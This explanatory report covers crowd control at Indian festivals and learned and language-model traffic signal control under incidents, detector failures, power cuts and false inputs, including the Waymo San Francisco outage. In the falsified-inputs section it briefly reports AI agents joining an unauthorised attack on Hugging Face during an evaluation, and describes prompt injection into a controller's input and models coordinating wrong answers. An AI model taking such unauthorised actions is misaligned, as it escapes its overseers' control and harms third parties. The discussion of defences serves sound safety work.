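Ashish Verma, a professor at the Indian Institute of Science who led the 2016 Kumbh Mela study, argues that India's problems with crowd management start with the authorities treating it as an administrative task for police and security staff, who rely on what he calls "kinetic force". In Deccan Herald's *Calm control*, he adds that the police see a crowd as numbers and overlook how people behave. India has not developed crowd dynamics as a scientific discipline or set up academic training for specialists, and he says the recommendations his team sent to the authorities after the study have produced no results.

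His fieldwork shows that a count can miss how people move. His team used cameras, drones, wearable sensors and surveys in Ujjain, and found that pilgrims walked faster even as the crowd around them grew denser. Groups also formed chains, holding hands or shoulders, and pushed past everyone else. Small bumps from such a chain can start a wave of pushing. A model built on the assumption that people always slow down in denser crowds would predict this movement incorrectly, and a model trained on laboratory experiments or simulated evacuations might too.

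Verma would never simply block people, because pressure builds when they are stuck and uncertain. He recommends keeping small batches of people in holding zones, with announcements such as "Your turn in 10 minutes", then sending them single file along one-way routes between railings. The staff need to understand why the batches are small, or they may release everyone at once when the crowd becomes impatient.

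Verma wants specialists and better science, but Prakash Singh, a retired police chief of Assam and Uttar Pradesh, wants the police to do their existing job properly. In Hindustan Times' *Lesson from stampedes*, he called the 2025 crush outside a Bengaluru stadium a policing failure. He said the police already had enough surveillance to see the crowd growing, and should have stopped people from converging and sent more staff. If he is right about Bengaluru, another source of warnings would have helped little. The placement of staff fits his account, since only 79 of the 515 people assigned to the event stood outside the gates, according to Hindustan Times.

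Experts formed these opinions largely after disasters, when mistakes are easiest to see, but an official list of causes supports them. The Indian Express' *Kolkata stampede kills 19* summarises a 2014 report by India's disaster authority, which names turnout far above expectations, admission beyond capacity, too few holding areas, and routes that are too narrow or not separated. A forecasting model could help anticipate high turnout, but the other problems mostly require space, barriers and staff willing to turn people away.

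### Old lanes, broken assumptions and lost experience

A city can't rebuild its streets before every festival. O. P. Singh concedes that nobody can widen a 200-year-old lane, though organisers can change how people move through it. Entry limits are also hard to apply when a festival has no tickets or time slots and visitors wander from site to site, as they do during Durga Puja in Kolkata.

Simple rules also fail when their assumptions no longer hold. An entry limit of 164 people a minute is safe only while 164 a minute can leave. If people sheltering from rain block half of the exit, only 82 a minute can leave, and the number inside grows by 82 a minute. A 200-square-metre space then gains 4 people per square metre in less than ten minutes, even though entrance staff are following the rule exactly. Max pressure has the same weakness after a crash closes a lane.

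Experience can also be lost. In Kolkata, young volunteers direct visitors, police decide when to close the gates, and organisers settle disputes. The Indian Express' *This pujo in Kolkata was marked by heartbreak* describes this arrangement as the product of years of local knowledge, but no substitute for professional safety planning. The committee at the site of the 2026 crush had run its festival for about 90 years and had just changed its leadership. In the Indian Express column *Beyond the pandal, behind the stampede*, a researcher of large events asks whether the volunteers, routines and plans for rain carried over to the new team, but nobody has yet answered. Written plans and regular drills would make such knowledge easier to pass on.

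Models and maps may be most useful for finding bottlenecks before the crowd arrives. Vij says satellite images and geographic software can identify narrow lanes, obstructions and open ground for holding areas. This does not require a generative model, although one could make the maps easier to search. A month-old satellite image will not show a food stall that opened this afternoon. O. P. Singh's remedy is for the organisers, an engineer, a fire officer and the local police chief to walk the lane together on the eve of the festival. They could measure each narrow point identified on the map as they go.

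## What happens in incidents, sensor failures and power cuts

When a crash closes a lane, an engineer can tell which assumption of max pressure has failed, because the saturation flow is a number in a file. A controller trained by reinforcement learning relies on a similar but unwritten assumption. In the simulator, queues nearly always shrank after getting a green light, so training favoured giving green to long queues. The only way to find out how such a controller handles a blocked road is to test it.

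### Blocked lanes in five simulated networks

The broadest comparison is *Robustness of Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control under Incidents* by Nguyen, Azevedo and colleagues (2025), who extended the SUMO simulator to block lanes at random places and times. Each simulated hour had two incidents, which closed anything from one lane to the whole road and lasted about 34 minutes on average.

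Nguyen and colleagues simulated drivers who could learn of a blockage from the radio, a roadside sign, the internet or the jam itself. Some then changed route, while those who drove past the blockage slowed to 8 km/h. Rerouting matters because it brings unusual traffic to intersections far from the crash, but the researchers had to assume how quickly drivers find out.

The study compared four learned controllers, none of them a language model, with four rule-based ones. IDQN trains a separate controller for each intersection on detailed lane measurements, and IPPO does the same with a different training method. MPLight learns from pressure and shares one trained network among all intersections. FMA2C adds regional controllers that set goals for the local ones. The rule-based controllers were a fixed plan, the simple version of max pressure, a "greedy" rule that serves the phase with the most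 approaching vehicles, and random choice.

The table gives average travel times in seconds with incidents, and the increase over the same network without incidents. The number of intersections follows each network's name.

| Controller | Grid, 16 | Cologne corridor, 3 | Cologne region, 8 | Ingolstadt corridor, 7 | Ingolstadt region, 21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed plan | 214 (+5%) | 117 (+53%) | 129 (+13%) | 176 (+50%) | 309 (+5%) |
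| Max pressure | 182 (+13%) | 190 (+47%) | 108 (+18%) | 111 (+39%) | 551 (0%) |
| Greedy | 161 (+11%) | 158 (+17%) | 93 (+10%) | 120 (+19%) | 334 (+11%) |
| Random | 256 (+5%) | 203 (+45%) | 178 (+7%) | 157 (+24%) | 349 (+7%) |
| IDQN | 192 (+32%) | 150 (+64%) | 102 (+18%) | 103 (+43%) | 263 (+8%) |
| MPLight | 187 (+17%) | 179 (+61%) | 107 (+8%) | 126 (+60%) | 307 (+8%) |
| IPPO | 271 (+21%) | 190 (+66%) | 178 (+61%) | 133 (+27%) | 337 (+9%) |
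| FMA2C | 234 (+9%) | 127 (+44%) | 109 (+11%) | 114 (+30%) | 282 (+12%) |

(For the Ingolstadt corridor, the published table lists the greedy rule twice and omits IDQN. The values here follow figures elsewhere in the paper.)

IDQN and the greedy rule were nearly equal on the grid without incidents, at about 146 and 145 seconds. With incidents, IDQN was 31 seconds slower. In the Cologne corridor, the fixed plan beat every learned controller. But IDQN was the fastest in both Ingolstadt networks, and in the larger one it beat the fixed plan by 46 seconds. Max pressure did worse there than picking phases at random, with or without incidents, so a simple rule isn't necessarily safe either.

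In every network, the same controller came first with and without incidents, though incidents changed the size of the gaps between controllers. The figures overstate how well the learned controllers perform, because each figure comes from the best stretch of consecutive training runs.

### Training with incidents

To see whether training on incidents would help, Nguyen and colleagues included them in the training of three of the learned controllers, then tested each controller in new incidents without further training. Travel times were shorter than after training on ordinary traffic in 7 of the 15 combinations of controller and network, and longer in 8. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the controllers overfitted to the particular blockages in their training.

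An earlier study by two members of the team, Rodrigues and Azevedo's *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control* (2019), found a clearer benefit at a single intersection. Controllers trained on incidents handled them better than conventional controllers did. Training can cover the limited number of ways one intersection can be blocked, but not all the combinations of place, time and closed lanes in a network.

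A controller could also keep learning after installation. On the simulated grid, average travel time under IDQN jumped from about 150 to nearly 400 seconds when incidents began, then recovered but stayed erratic. Under MPLight and FMA2C, it rose less at first, by about 60 and 25 seconds, but got worse as training continued. FMA2C did adapt in the Ingolstadt region, where travel time settled at 303 seconds, compared with 334 under the greedy rule. On a real street, drivers would face the delays while the controller retrained, so a city should retrain any controller in a simulator and test the result before installing it.

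Detecting the blockage directly gives better protection. *Reinforcement Learning of Communication in a Mesh of Small Language Models* (Turkcan, 2026) describes a check that needs no language model. It raises a warning when a road that normally delivers at least five vehicles per cycle delivers at most one, despite having green time and no queue at the signal. Intersections upstream then send less traffic towards the blockage. The check works only on roads busy enough that a nearly empty cycle is unusual, so it would miss a crash on a quiet street at night.

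### Dead and miscounting detectors

Roadworks can cut a detector's cable, and dirt can cover a camera. If the software records the missing count as zero, a full lane looks the same as an empty one. A max pressure controller will then keep that lane on red as long as another phase has positive pressure.

A dead detector beyond the intersection has the opposite effect, making the controller send more vehicles into a road that is nearly full. With 20 vehicles waiting, 18 on the road ahead and a saturation flow of 0.5 vehicles per second, a movement contributes 1 to the pressure of its phase. If the failed detector reports zero vehicles ahead, the contribution rises to 10. A detector stuck in the "on" position makes an actuated signal hold green for an empty approach until the maximum time runs out. Miscounts cause the same problems on a smaller scale and are harder to notice.

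Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *HALight*, removed up to 40 per cent of lane measurements in simulations of two road networks in Hangzhou. In heavy traffic on the Gudang network, all six learned controllers beat the fixed plan with complete data. With 20 per cent of the lanes missing, four of the six were slower than the fixed plan, by 8 to 10 per cent. At 40 per cent, three failed to train. The fixed plan stayed at 333 seconds because it uses no detectors.

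Their own controller, HALight, did only slightly worse at 40 per cent, where its time rose from 304 to 314 seconds. It partly makes up for missing counts by using stored earlier measurements and information from neighbouring intersections. All six had trained with missing data. Rodrigues and Azevedo found that controllers trained without sensor failures were very sensitive to small changes in their inputs.

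Another approach is to estimate the missing data. *Reinforcement Learning Approaches for Traffic Signal Control under Missing Data* (Mei, Li and colleagues, 2023) does this for intersections without sensors and reports better results than conventional control in simulation. However, estimates learned from ordinary traffic are likely to be least accurate during a road crash.

Simpler protections cover much of the problem. The software should record a missing value as unknown, never as zero. It can also compare neighbouring detectors: if one counts 40 vehicles leaving a signal and the next counts none arriving, either the second detector has failed or the road between them is blocked, and both need attention. Until the detector is repaired, the controller can give its approach a fixed green time in every cycle.

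### Missing and false incident reports

A false incident report does more harm than a missing one. If nobody reports a crash, a language model that only adjusts weights changes nothing, and the underlying controller performs as it would have alone. A false report makes traffic worse than it would be without the language model, because the system takes green time from a road that was working normally. The "virtual traffic police" tests by Wei and colleagues included no false or missing reports.

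Turkcan's check can also test whether reports are accurate. If ten vehicles a cycle keep arriving from a road reported as closed, the report is wrong, out of date or about another road. The system can then drop the change and alert an operator. Partial closures are harder to confirm this way because some vehicles still get through.

Accurate information doesn't guarantee a good response. Turkcan gave one conventional controller the true place and time of every incident, and it averaged 124.5 seconds of delay per person. A controller that relied on warnings from the intersections averaged 116.9 seconds. A city therefore has to test how the system responds to correct reports as well as whether it detects false ones.

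### Answers that arrive too late

A language model on a remote server may answer late because the connection is slow or the server is busy, leaving the controller to act on old queue counts. Guo and colleagues found that their system took an average of 9.09 seconds to answer a small batch of prompts. In that time, four or five vehicles leave a lane that discharges one every two seconds, so a queue of six may be almost gone by the time the controller extends its green light.

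Average response time is a poor guide to how slow the slowest answers will be. *LIDSA* reports tests of language models that decide which vehicles go first at an intersection without signals. Kimi K2 took more than 5 seconds on average. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite averaged 1.6 seconds, and none of its 67 answers exceeded the 5-second limit. But a model that exceeded the limit 1 per cent of the time would still have about an even chance of giving 67 answers in a row on time. At one decision every 30 seconds, that model would give about 29 late answers a day at a single intersection.

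A deadline protects against late or missing answers from the generative model. If no valid answer has arrived when the next decision is due, the conventional controller decides, and the software discards any late answer so that it can't affect a later decision. Shi proposes treating malformed answers the same way. The design still needs a real test, because Shi describes the paper's results, including the absence of violations after filtering, as illustrative figures to be replaced with actual simulation output.

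Faulty answers can be common. In Guo and colleagues' busiest Hangzhou dataset, 9.23 per cent of one model's outputs were incoherent, repetitive or against the rules. The rate fell to 0.163 per cent with corrections from a stronger model. At 2,880 decisions a day, faulty answers would fall from about 266 to about five.

### Evacuations

An evacuation sends far more traffic in one direction than a controller's training is likely to have covered, so the controller may make poor decisions. Ordinary safety settings can also become the main limit on traffic flow.

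An outbound lane with a saturation flow of 1,800 vehicles an hour might receive 1,700. The controller limits the lane's green to 45 seconds when another road is waiting. The side street then gets its minimum of 15 seconds, and the two changeovers take 10 seconds in total. The outbound lane has green for 45 of every 70 seconds and passes about 1,160 vehicles an hour, so its queue grows by about 540 an hour. A maximum green of 150 seconds would raise the flow to about 1,540, which is still too low. The green would have to last about seven minutes to serve all 1,700, and closing the side street would be more sensible.

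No controller can make that change within its normal limits, however well it is trained. Engineers need to prepare a separate evacuation plan with longer green lights, decide in advance who may activate it, and station officers at side streets that will close. Training on surges can help with smaller peaks. According to Nguyen and colleagues, Rodrigues and Azevedo's controller handled sudden surges at one intersection if its training had included them.

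### Dark signals

A power cut can disable the detectors, the controller, the malfunction monitor and the lamps together, leaving the signal unable even to flash red. California and many other American states require drivers to treat a dark signal as a stop sign, but drivers may not notice the signal at night. Pedestrians lose the time reserved for them to cross. When San Francisco lost power, some driverless cars stopped in the road.

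An intersection's capacity falls sharply when its signals stop working. If vehicles take turns and one enters every three seconds, 1,200 get through in an hour. With working signals, 3,200 would get through if two phases, each serving two lanes, were green for a total of 80 seconds in every 90-second cycle and each lane passed one vehicle every two seconds of green.

When a power cut turns off the signals at an intersection, the direct protections are batteries in the signal cabinet, portable stop signs and police officers. Batteries last only a few hours, so a city also needs a list of the intersections that should get officers first. Better software cannot help at the dark intersection, but it may still be able to control neighbouring signals that have power. *MalLight* (2024) studies coordinated learned control in simulated networks with malfunctioning signals.

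### Few tests of language models in these conditions

Few published tests of language-model controllers include incidents, noise or missing data, and those that do appear to have been run only in simulation. None appears to cover a power cut or a detector that stops working for several hours.

Turkcan's incident test is the most demanding. He trained three small Qwen3.5 models, with 0.8 to 4 billion parameters, to imitate the conventional controller that passes warnings between intersections. The models ran 16 signals during three simultaneous 25-minute blockages. In ten severe scenarios, letting the models exchange messages cut the average delay per person from 370–387 seconds to 350–363. But the conventional controller they imitated averaged 331 seconds in the same scenarios, so replacing it with a language model increased delays.

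Guo and colleagues simulated extreme weather by cutting top speed by 30 per cent and acceleration by half. Travel times under their HeraldLight system rose by an average of 42 per cent, though they were still the shortest of the three methods tested. A trip at 70 per cent of normal speed takes 43 per cent longer even on an empty road with no signals, so the rise is due more to slower driving than to the controller.

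In an older test, *iLLM-TSC* (Pang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) simulated noise and the loss of 20 per cent of data messages at one intersection. GPT-4 reviewed the choices of a reinforcement-learning controller and could trigger up to three revisions. Decisions were based on 5-second steps. A simulator can pause while GPT-4 responds, but on a street all the revisions would have to fit into the available time.

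### What average travel time leaves out

If 100 of 10,000 drivers, one of whom could be driving an ambulance, are stuck for an extra 20 minutes, the average travel time rises by only 12 seconds. On a five-minute trip, that is 4 per cent, small enough to be mistaken for ordinary variation.

Turkcan compared two conventional controllers in 40 simulated incidents, one that shared warnings between intersections and one that used only local measurements. Their average delays were almost equal, at 116.9 seconds per person with shared warnings and 118.1 without. In their worst runs, the averages were 302.9 and 342.8 seconds, and in a second set of 40 incidents the gap between the worst runs grew to 141 seconds. A city that looked only at the overall averages would miss this difference and see no reason to pay for communication between intersections.

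Travel time includes driving as well as waiting, which hides increases in waiting. When HALight lost 40 per cent of its lane data in heavy traffic at Gudang, travel time rose by 3 per cent but waiting time rose by 41 per cent, from 26.5 to 37.4 seconds.

Recovery time is another common omission. If a road is completely blocked for $B$ hours while $a$ vehicles arrive per hour, and it can pass $c$ per hour after reopening, the queue takes this long to clear:

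$$T=\frac{aB}{c-a}$$

If a road that can carry 900 vehicles an hour is blocked for half an hour, the queue then takes one hour to clear when 600 vehicles arrive per hour, but four hours when 800 do. In Nguyen and colleagues' one-hour simulations, an incident could begin as late as 20 minutes before the end, so many runs must have stopped before traffic recovered.

A proper test would run until the queues clear and count the vehicles that never finished their trips. It would report the worst runs and the longest waits alongside the average, with separate figures for pedestrians and emergency vehicles. Turkcan's measure includes pedestrians but combines them with people in cars. The test should also report how often the fallback took over and for how long, because if a system spends a fifth of its time on a fixed plan, part of its good record comes from that plan.

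### Falsified inputs

People can also corrupt the data on purpose. False vehicle reports can make an empty road look busy, and a stranger can insert text into a language model's input that the model treats as an instruction. The effect on the street is similar to that of a broken detector or a mistaken report, but an attacker can time it to do the most harm and keep it going.

Cross-checking is the first defence. In one test, Turkcan made a single intersection send a false warning in every cycle. The system ignored these warnings because it acted only after two different intersections had reported the same road. This rule could also delay genuine warnings, since often only the intersection just beyond a blockage can observe it directly. Turkcan's main results did not use the rule, so they don't show how many genuine warnings it would delay.

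Agreement between sources also means little if the same person controls several of them. In a separate test on arithmetic problems, Turkcan had four of eight language models submit the same wrong answer with high confidence, and the accuracy of a majority vote fell to zero. When the other models scored every answer themselves, accuracy was 51 per cent, compared with 67 per cent without the attack. This is a reason for traffic systems to compare different kinds of evidence, such as a camera and a pavement detector, rather than count how many app users report the same crash.

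Other defences limit the damage when a false input gets through. The network that receives public reports should be separate from the one carrying signal commands. The language model needs permission to propose a phase or a weight, but not to edit the minimum green times or turn off an alarm. Limited permissions also matter when nobody attacks the system, because AI agents can take unauthorised actions themselves. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 700 OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation joined an unauthorised attack on the company Hugging Face in July 2026.

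Hard limits on commands slow any remaining harm. Turkcan's simulated signals could move at most 5 seconds of green from one phase to the other in each 90-second cycle. A false report would take six minutes to shift 20 seconds of green, which gives an operator some time to notice. The same limit slows the response to a real crash, so a city has to choose between the two risks.

### Choosing a fallback

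| Fallback | What it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Last valid plan | A working controller | Goes out of date as traffic changes |
| Fixed plan | A working controller, a stored plan and a correct clock | Does not respond to incidents |
| Flashing red | Power for the flasher and lamps | Low capacity and no protected crossing time |
| Police control | Trained officers | Slow to arrive, and too few for a large outage |

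Keeping the last valid plan makes sense for a cycle or two because it avoids a sudden change when the connection drops briefly. It is a poor choice if the plan was based on a false report or is only a command to keep one road green. After a few minutes, a fixed plan for that time of day is safer.

The delay added by a fixed plan varies. In the Gudang network, it was 9 per cent slower than HALight with complete data. In Turkcan's incidents, a plan that split the green equally averaged 157 seconds of delay per person, compared with 118 for the local adaptive controller. A plan based on recent traffic counts would probably have done better.

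If the controller and lamps still work, signals should fall back to the fixed plan before flashing red, because flashing red greatly reduces capacity. Flashing red is the right response when an electrical fault makes the normal display unsafe. Officers can see a blocked road and wave an ambulance through, which a stored plan cannot do.

### Testing the switch

A fallback is useful only if it activates at the right moment. Nguyen and colleagues describe a 2024 system that switches from a learned controller to a cyclic plan when its observations become too poor. Hu and colleagues' results show how hard it is to set the threshold for switching. In the Gudang network, one learned controller moved traffic faster than the fixed plan when data was missing from 10 per cent of lanes, but slower at 20 per cent. Another controller, HALight, was still faster than the fixed plan at 40 per cent. Each controller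 therefore needs its own threshold, which a city should retest after every update.

The switch can also fail in ways that testing the model would not reveal. If data quality hovers around the threshold, the signal may alternate between two plans and lose coordination with neighbouring signals. Setting different thresholds for entering and leaving the fallback prevents this. For example, the signal could enter it when 20 per cent of the data is missing and leave when only 10 per cent is. A mid-cycle change must not cut short a pedestrian crossing. When the signal leaves the fallback, the software must delete old commands, or a weight set for yesterday's crash may still apply.

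A language model can give a correctly formatted answer that favours the wrong road, so the switch to the fallback also needs a trigger based on traffic conditions, such as a queue that keeps growing despite green lights. The fallback must not depend on the part that failed. If a fixed plan is stored on the same remote server as the language model, losing that server makes both unavailable.

If the switch to a fallback works 19 times out of 20, a server fault that affects 1,000 intersections will leave about 50 without a working fallback. Engineers can find many of these switching faults by disconnecting the server, a detector and the power supply in turn, first in a workshop and then at a quiet intersection with officers present. They should also check that normal control returns when each is reconnected.

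## How errors spread through a network

An error at one intersection can cause more delay elsewhere than where it began. The vehicles that one controller releases join the queue at the next, many signals may run copies of the same software, and drivers react to what they hear about the traffic. Disconnecting a server at one quiet intersection therefore shows how that signal recovers on its own, but not what happens when neighbouring signals also have problems.

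### How one full road blocks the next

Suppose the road between two intersections has room for 30 vehicles and starts empty. The upstream controller serves its longest queue and sends 25 vehicles onto the road every cycle, but the downstream signal lets only 15 out. The road gains 10 vehicles a cycle and is full after three.

From then on, only 15 vehicles a cycle can enter, however long the green lasts. Some drivers follow the car in front anyway, get stuck in the intersection and block the cross street. If this halves the cross street's normal flow of 20 vehicles a cycle, the intersection passes 25 a cycle in total. A controller that sent only 15 vehicles forward from the start would have kept the total at 35.

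The cross street now gains 10 waiting vehicles a cycle. If the street has room for 40, the queue reaches the previous intersection after four cycles. Once the blockage spreads around all four sides of a city block, each queue blocks the one behind it and no vehicle can move, which is gridlock in the strict sense.

Sharing information between neighbouring signals, as CoLLMLight does, can help a controller hold traffic back before a network locks up. But a method that works well on one street layout may still cause lock-ups on another. In the simulations in *Slower but Faster* (2026), traffic on one network had lower delays without signals than with them. On a network with altered connections, traffic without signals formed circulating rings that blocked one another, and vehicles could not find a gap to enter. The simulator removed about 1,350 jammed vehicles per run there without signals,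 compared with 263 under actuated control.

When a traffic simulator removes a stuck vehicle, it also frees the vehicles behind it, which does not happen on real streets. A simulation study that reports travel times should therefore also report how many vehicles the simulator removed.

### Why an overfull area recovers slowly

Engineers can plot the total flow through an area against the number of vehicles in it. The curve, which they call the macroscopic fundamental diagram, rises to a peak, then falls as vehicles start to block one another. According to *A comparative study of Macroscopic Fundamental Diagrams of arterial road networks* (2011), the first convincing evidence from real streets came from Yokohama, Japan, where Geroliminis and Daganzo found such a curve in 2007 and 2008.

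*The Spatial Variability of Vehicle Densities as Determinant of Urban Network Capacity* (2011) describes a simulated network in which flow was highest at about 35 vehicles per kilometre of road. At 40 or more, flow fell over time even though the number of vehicles stayed the same. Above 70, most runs ended in gridlock within two hours. If a city centre with 200 kilometres of road behaved the same way, flow would be highest with about 7,000 vehicles, and adding only 1,000 more would make it decline over time.

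The recovery formula for a single blocked road assumes that full capacity returns as soon as the road reopens. An overfull area recovers its capacity more slowly. Suppose vehicles in an area complete 4,000 trips an hour when there are 2,000 of them, 5,000 when there are 3,000, and only 3,500 when there are 5,000. On a normal afternoon, 4,000 vehicles enter each hour and 4,000 finish their trips.

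A bad signal plan then traps extra traffic until the area holds 5,000 vehicles. Engineers correct the plan, but 4,000 vehicles an hour still arrive and only 3,500 leave. The area keeps filling, even though it easily handled the same demand an hour earlier.

To reverse this, the city has to hold traffic at the edge of the area. If it admits 2,500 vehicles an hour, and the rate of completed trips rises steadily as the area empties, getting back to 3,000 vehicles takes about an hour and a quarter. Around 1,800 vehicles have to wait outside in the meantime. A controller that responds only to its own queues would let more traffic in, because the longest queues are now at the edge.

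The area may also carry less traffic while it empties than while it fills, even with the same number of vehicles. *A comparative study of Macroscopic Fundamental Diagrams of arterial road networks* links this effect to changes in how unevenly vehicles are spread across the streets. The Yokohama study did not observe the effect, though later theory suggests it should be common.

### Copies of one model

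Suppose 200 intersections use the same language model, and each makes a wrong choice in one decision out of 100. If the errors are independent, about two signals are wrong at any moment, and drivers can usually get around them. If all the errors have a shared cause, such as a sentence in the weather bulletin that the model misreads, all 200 signals are wrong at once in one decision out of 100, which is about 29 times a day if they make a decision every 30 seconds. A test at one intersection would show 99 per cent accuracy in both cases.

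Errors can also spread through systems that run on simple rules. An error in a shared clock can put a whole district's fixed signal plans out of step with those of neighboring districts. Engineers can usually predict the effects of a clock error, but nobody can list in advance which sentences a language model will misread. A city can limit the damage by updating a few intersections first and comparing them with the rest for a week or two, though this catches only problems that occur during the comparison.

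### The San Francisco power cut

When many copies of one system operate in the same city, they can meet the same unusual condition at once. This happened to driverless taxis in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of the city and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo had hundreds of cars in the area.

Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes requests confirmation from a remote worker before it goes. Waymo's blog post *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that the fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in these requests created a backlog, and some of the waiting cars added to the congestion. The company had introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was smaller.

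The most detailed figures come from Waymo (2026), a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo vehicles spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer, and over 96 per cent of these ended with the car driving on by itself. Workers had to retrieve the other cars. Some signals had been dark since noon, but requests did not far exceed the usual volume until about 5 p.m. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 p.m. and resumed it in most of the city the next day.

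KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and SFCTA, the county's transport authority, both reported the stops as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. That can't be right, because only 829 vehicles were in the area and one car could stop several times. Waymo also points out that ordinary congestion or other drivers caused some of the stops, so dividing the 1,593 stops by the 7,000 crossings does not give a failure rate.

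A backlog like this can appear suddenly. KQED reported in March 2026 that Waymo employed 70 remote operators for about 3,000 vehicles nationwide. If all 70 were on duty and each request took 30 seconds, they could answer 140 requests a minute. At 120 requests a minute, few cars would wait. At 160, the backlog would grow by 20 cars a minute. After 15 minutes, 300 cars would be stopped, and each new one would wait more than two minutes.

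According to SFCTA, at least three of the stalled cars got in the way of emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one waited on hold for 53 minutes. According to Mass Transit's *CA* (2026), the mayor texted Waymo's chief executive at 5:46 p.m. about a car blocking a fire truck.

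Some robotaxis also blocked other robotaxis. Stanford CIS, a centre at Stanford's law school, noted that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the software and the remote staff treat every car as independent.

City supervisors questioned Waymo at a hearing on 2 March 2026. Its representatives apologised but declined to say how long disabled cars had obstructed traffic or when the company would have more operators. The company had already added an alert for sudden surges in requests and a way to mark a region as blacked out. A Waymo manager explained that cars in such a region no longer need to send a request before crossing a dark intersection (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*).

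The state also changed its rules. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* announces that companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds, and that local emergency officials may issue electronic orders to keep driverless vehicles out of an area. The emergency provisions took effect on 1 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles adopted new autonomous vehicle regulations*.

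Waymo's changes address power cuts, but the fleet has since had trouble in other conditions. In July 2026, cars idling in holiday gridlock ran out of charge and blocked traffic for hours (Trock, 2026, *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*). In November, several cars got stuck on flooded streets and caused jams, and the company paused service (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). Waymo suspended all service in San Francisco from 4 a.m. on 23 November, before the next storms arrived (Barmann, 2026, *Monday Morning Headlines*).

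The case involved a private vehicle fleet rather than a city control system, and Waymo attributes the problem to its confirmation procedure, not to a language model's mistake. It is still relevant to signal control, because stopping to ask for help is safe for one car but harmful when hundreds do it at once. A city whose signals all refer unusual situations to the same control room would risk a similar backlog. As a last resort, Waymo can take its cars off the road before a storm, but a city still needs its traffic signals.

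### Advice that moves the congestion

Traffic advice can be correct when an app sends it and wrong by the time drivers have followed it. Suppose 1,000 drivers choose between two routes, and each route takes 10 minutes plus one minute for every 100 drivers on it. If 500 drivers take each route, every trip takes 15 minutes. If all 1,000 take route A, every trip takes 20 minutes, while the empty route B would take 10.

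If a navigation app responds to a jam on route A by recommending route B to every driver, the whole jam moves to B. B then takes 20 minutes and A takes 10, so the next update sends everyone back to A. The app always recommends the route that is faster at the time, but every trip takes five minutes longer than it would if drivers split evenly between the two routes.

Partial advice avoids this. Moving one driver from A to B shortens A by 0.01 minutes and lengthens B by the same amount, so it takes 50 drivers to reduce the gap between the routes by one minute. If the app redirects $k$ drivers for each minute of difference, the gap $G$ changes as follows from one update to the next:

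$$G_{t+1}=G_t\left(1-\frac{k}{50}\right)$$

The table starts with all 1,000 drivers on route A, which is then 10 minutes slower than route B. A negative gap means that B has become the slower route.

| Drivers redirected per minute of difference | Gap after one update | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 5 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 75 | −5 | 2.5 | −1.25 |
| 100 | −10 | 10 | −10 |

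Redirecting 50 drivers per minute leaves no room for error, although it looks ideal. If two competing apps each do it, the total is 100 and the full swing returns. If the app uses travel times from one update earlier, redirecting 50 produces a repeating cycle of gaps: 10, 0, −10, −10, 0 and 10. Redirecting 25 still works with the old data, producing gaps of 10, 5, 0, −2.5, −2.5 and −1.25, which continue to shrink. A cautious correction is slower but leaves room for error in estimating how many drivers will comply.

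Staggering the advice has a similar effect. The app could divide the drivers into ten groups of 100 and measure travel times again before advising each group. Once the first five groups had moved to B, both routes would take 15 minutes and the other five groups could stay on A. This works only if drivers respond quickly enough for the new measurements to reflect their choices.

### Language-model agents on two roads

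A congestion warning can also keep AI agents off a less-crowded road. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had 50 copies of GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, choose between two identical roads for 60 simulated days. The trip took 60 minutes when the copies split evenly between the roads.

Without a public report, the agents behaved like the drivers in the example above. On one day, 29 of the 50 agents were on the slower road. The next day all 29 switched, 19 of the other 21 stayed, and the split became 2 to 48. Average travel time was 96 minutes. Telling everyone which road had been less crowded the day before reduced it to 64 minutes.

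The researchers then added a warning that many drivers were expected to switch to that road. About 96 per cent of the agents ended up on the other road, and the average trip rose to 95 minutes. At a split of 47 to 3, an agent on the crowded road could have cut its trip from 95 minutes to 26 if it alone had switched, but agents rarely did. The pattern was still there after 100 days.

The agents had different travel histories and slightly different instructions about how much to value their time, and their answers included some randomness. Increasing that randomness hardly changed the effect of the warning. Copies of the same model can therefore make nearly the same choices even when their histories differ.

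Warning only some of the agents worked much better. In groups of 20, where the others received the previous day's travel times, average travel time was 71 minutes with nobody warned, 65 with five warned and 95 with all 20 warned. About 70 per cent of the agents with travel times chose the previously emptier road, compared with 4 per cent of the warned ones. If a share $w$ gets the warning, the roads balance when:

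$$0.70(1-w)+0.04w=0.50$$

This gives a $w$ of about 0.30. A city could not rely on that number because the response varies between models. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash shifted in the same direction under the same warning, but the warning added only about 3 and 5 minutes, respectively. Letting the original model reason before answering lowered its average to between 70 and 75 minutes. A newer model, GPT-6 Luna, crowded onto one road at its default reasoning setting even without the warning.

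Human players did not have this problem. Twelve groups of 20 people averaged about 62 minutes, with or without the warning. Some people habitually took the road that had been emptier before, and others avoided it. This may have kept the roads balanced, but the experiment did not isolate the cause. When five people shared the roads with 15 agents, the people learned to take the emptier road and averaged 44 minutes, while the agents averaged 80.

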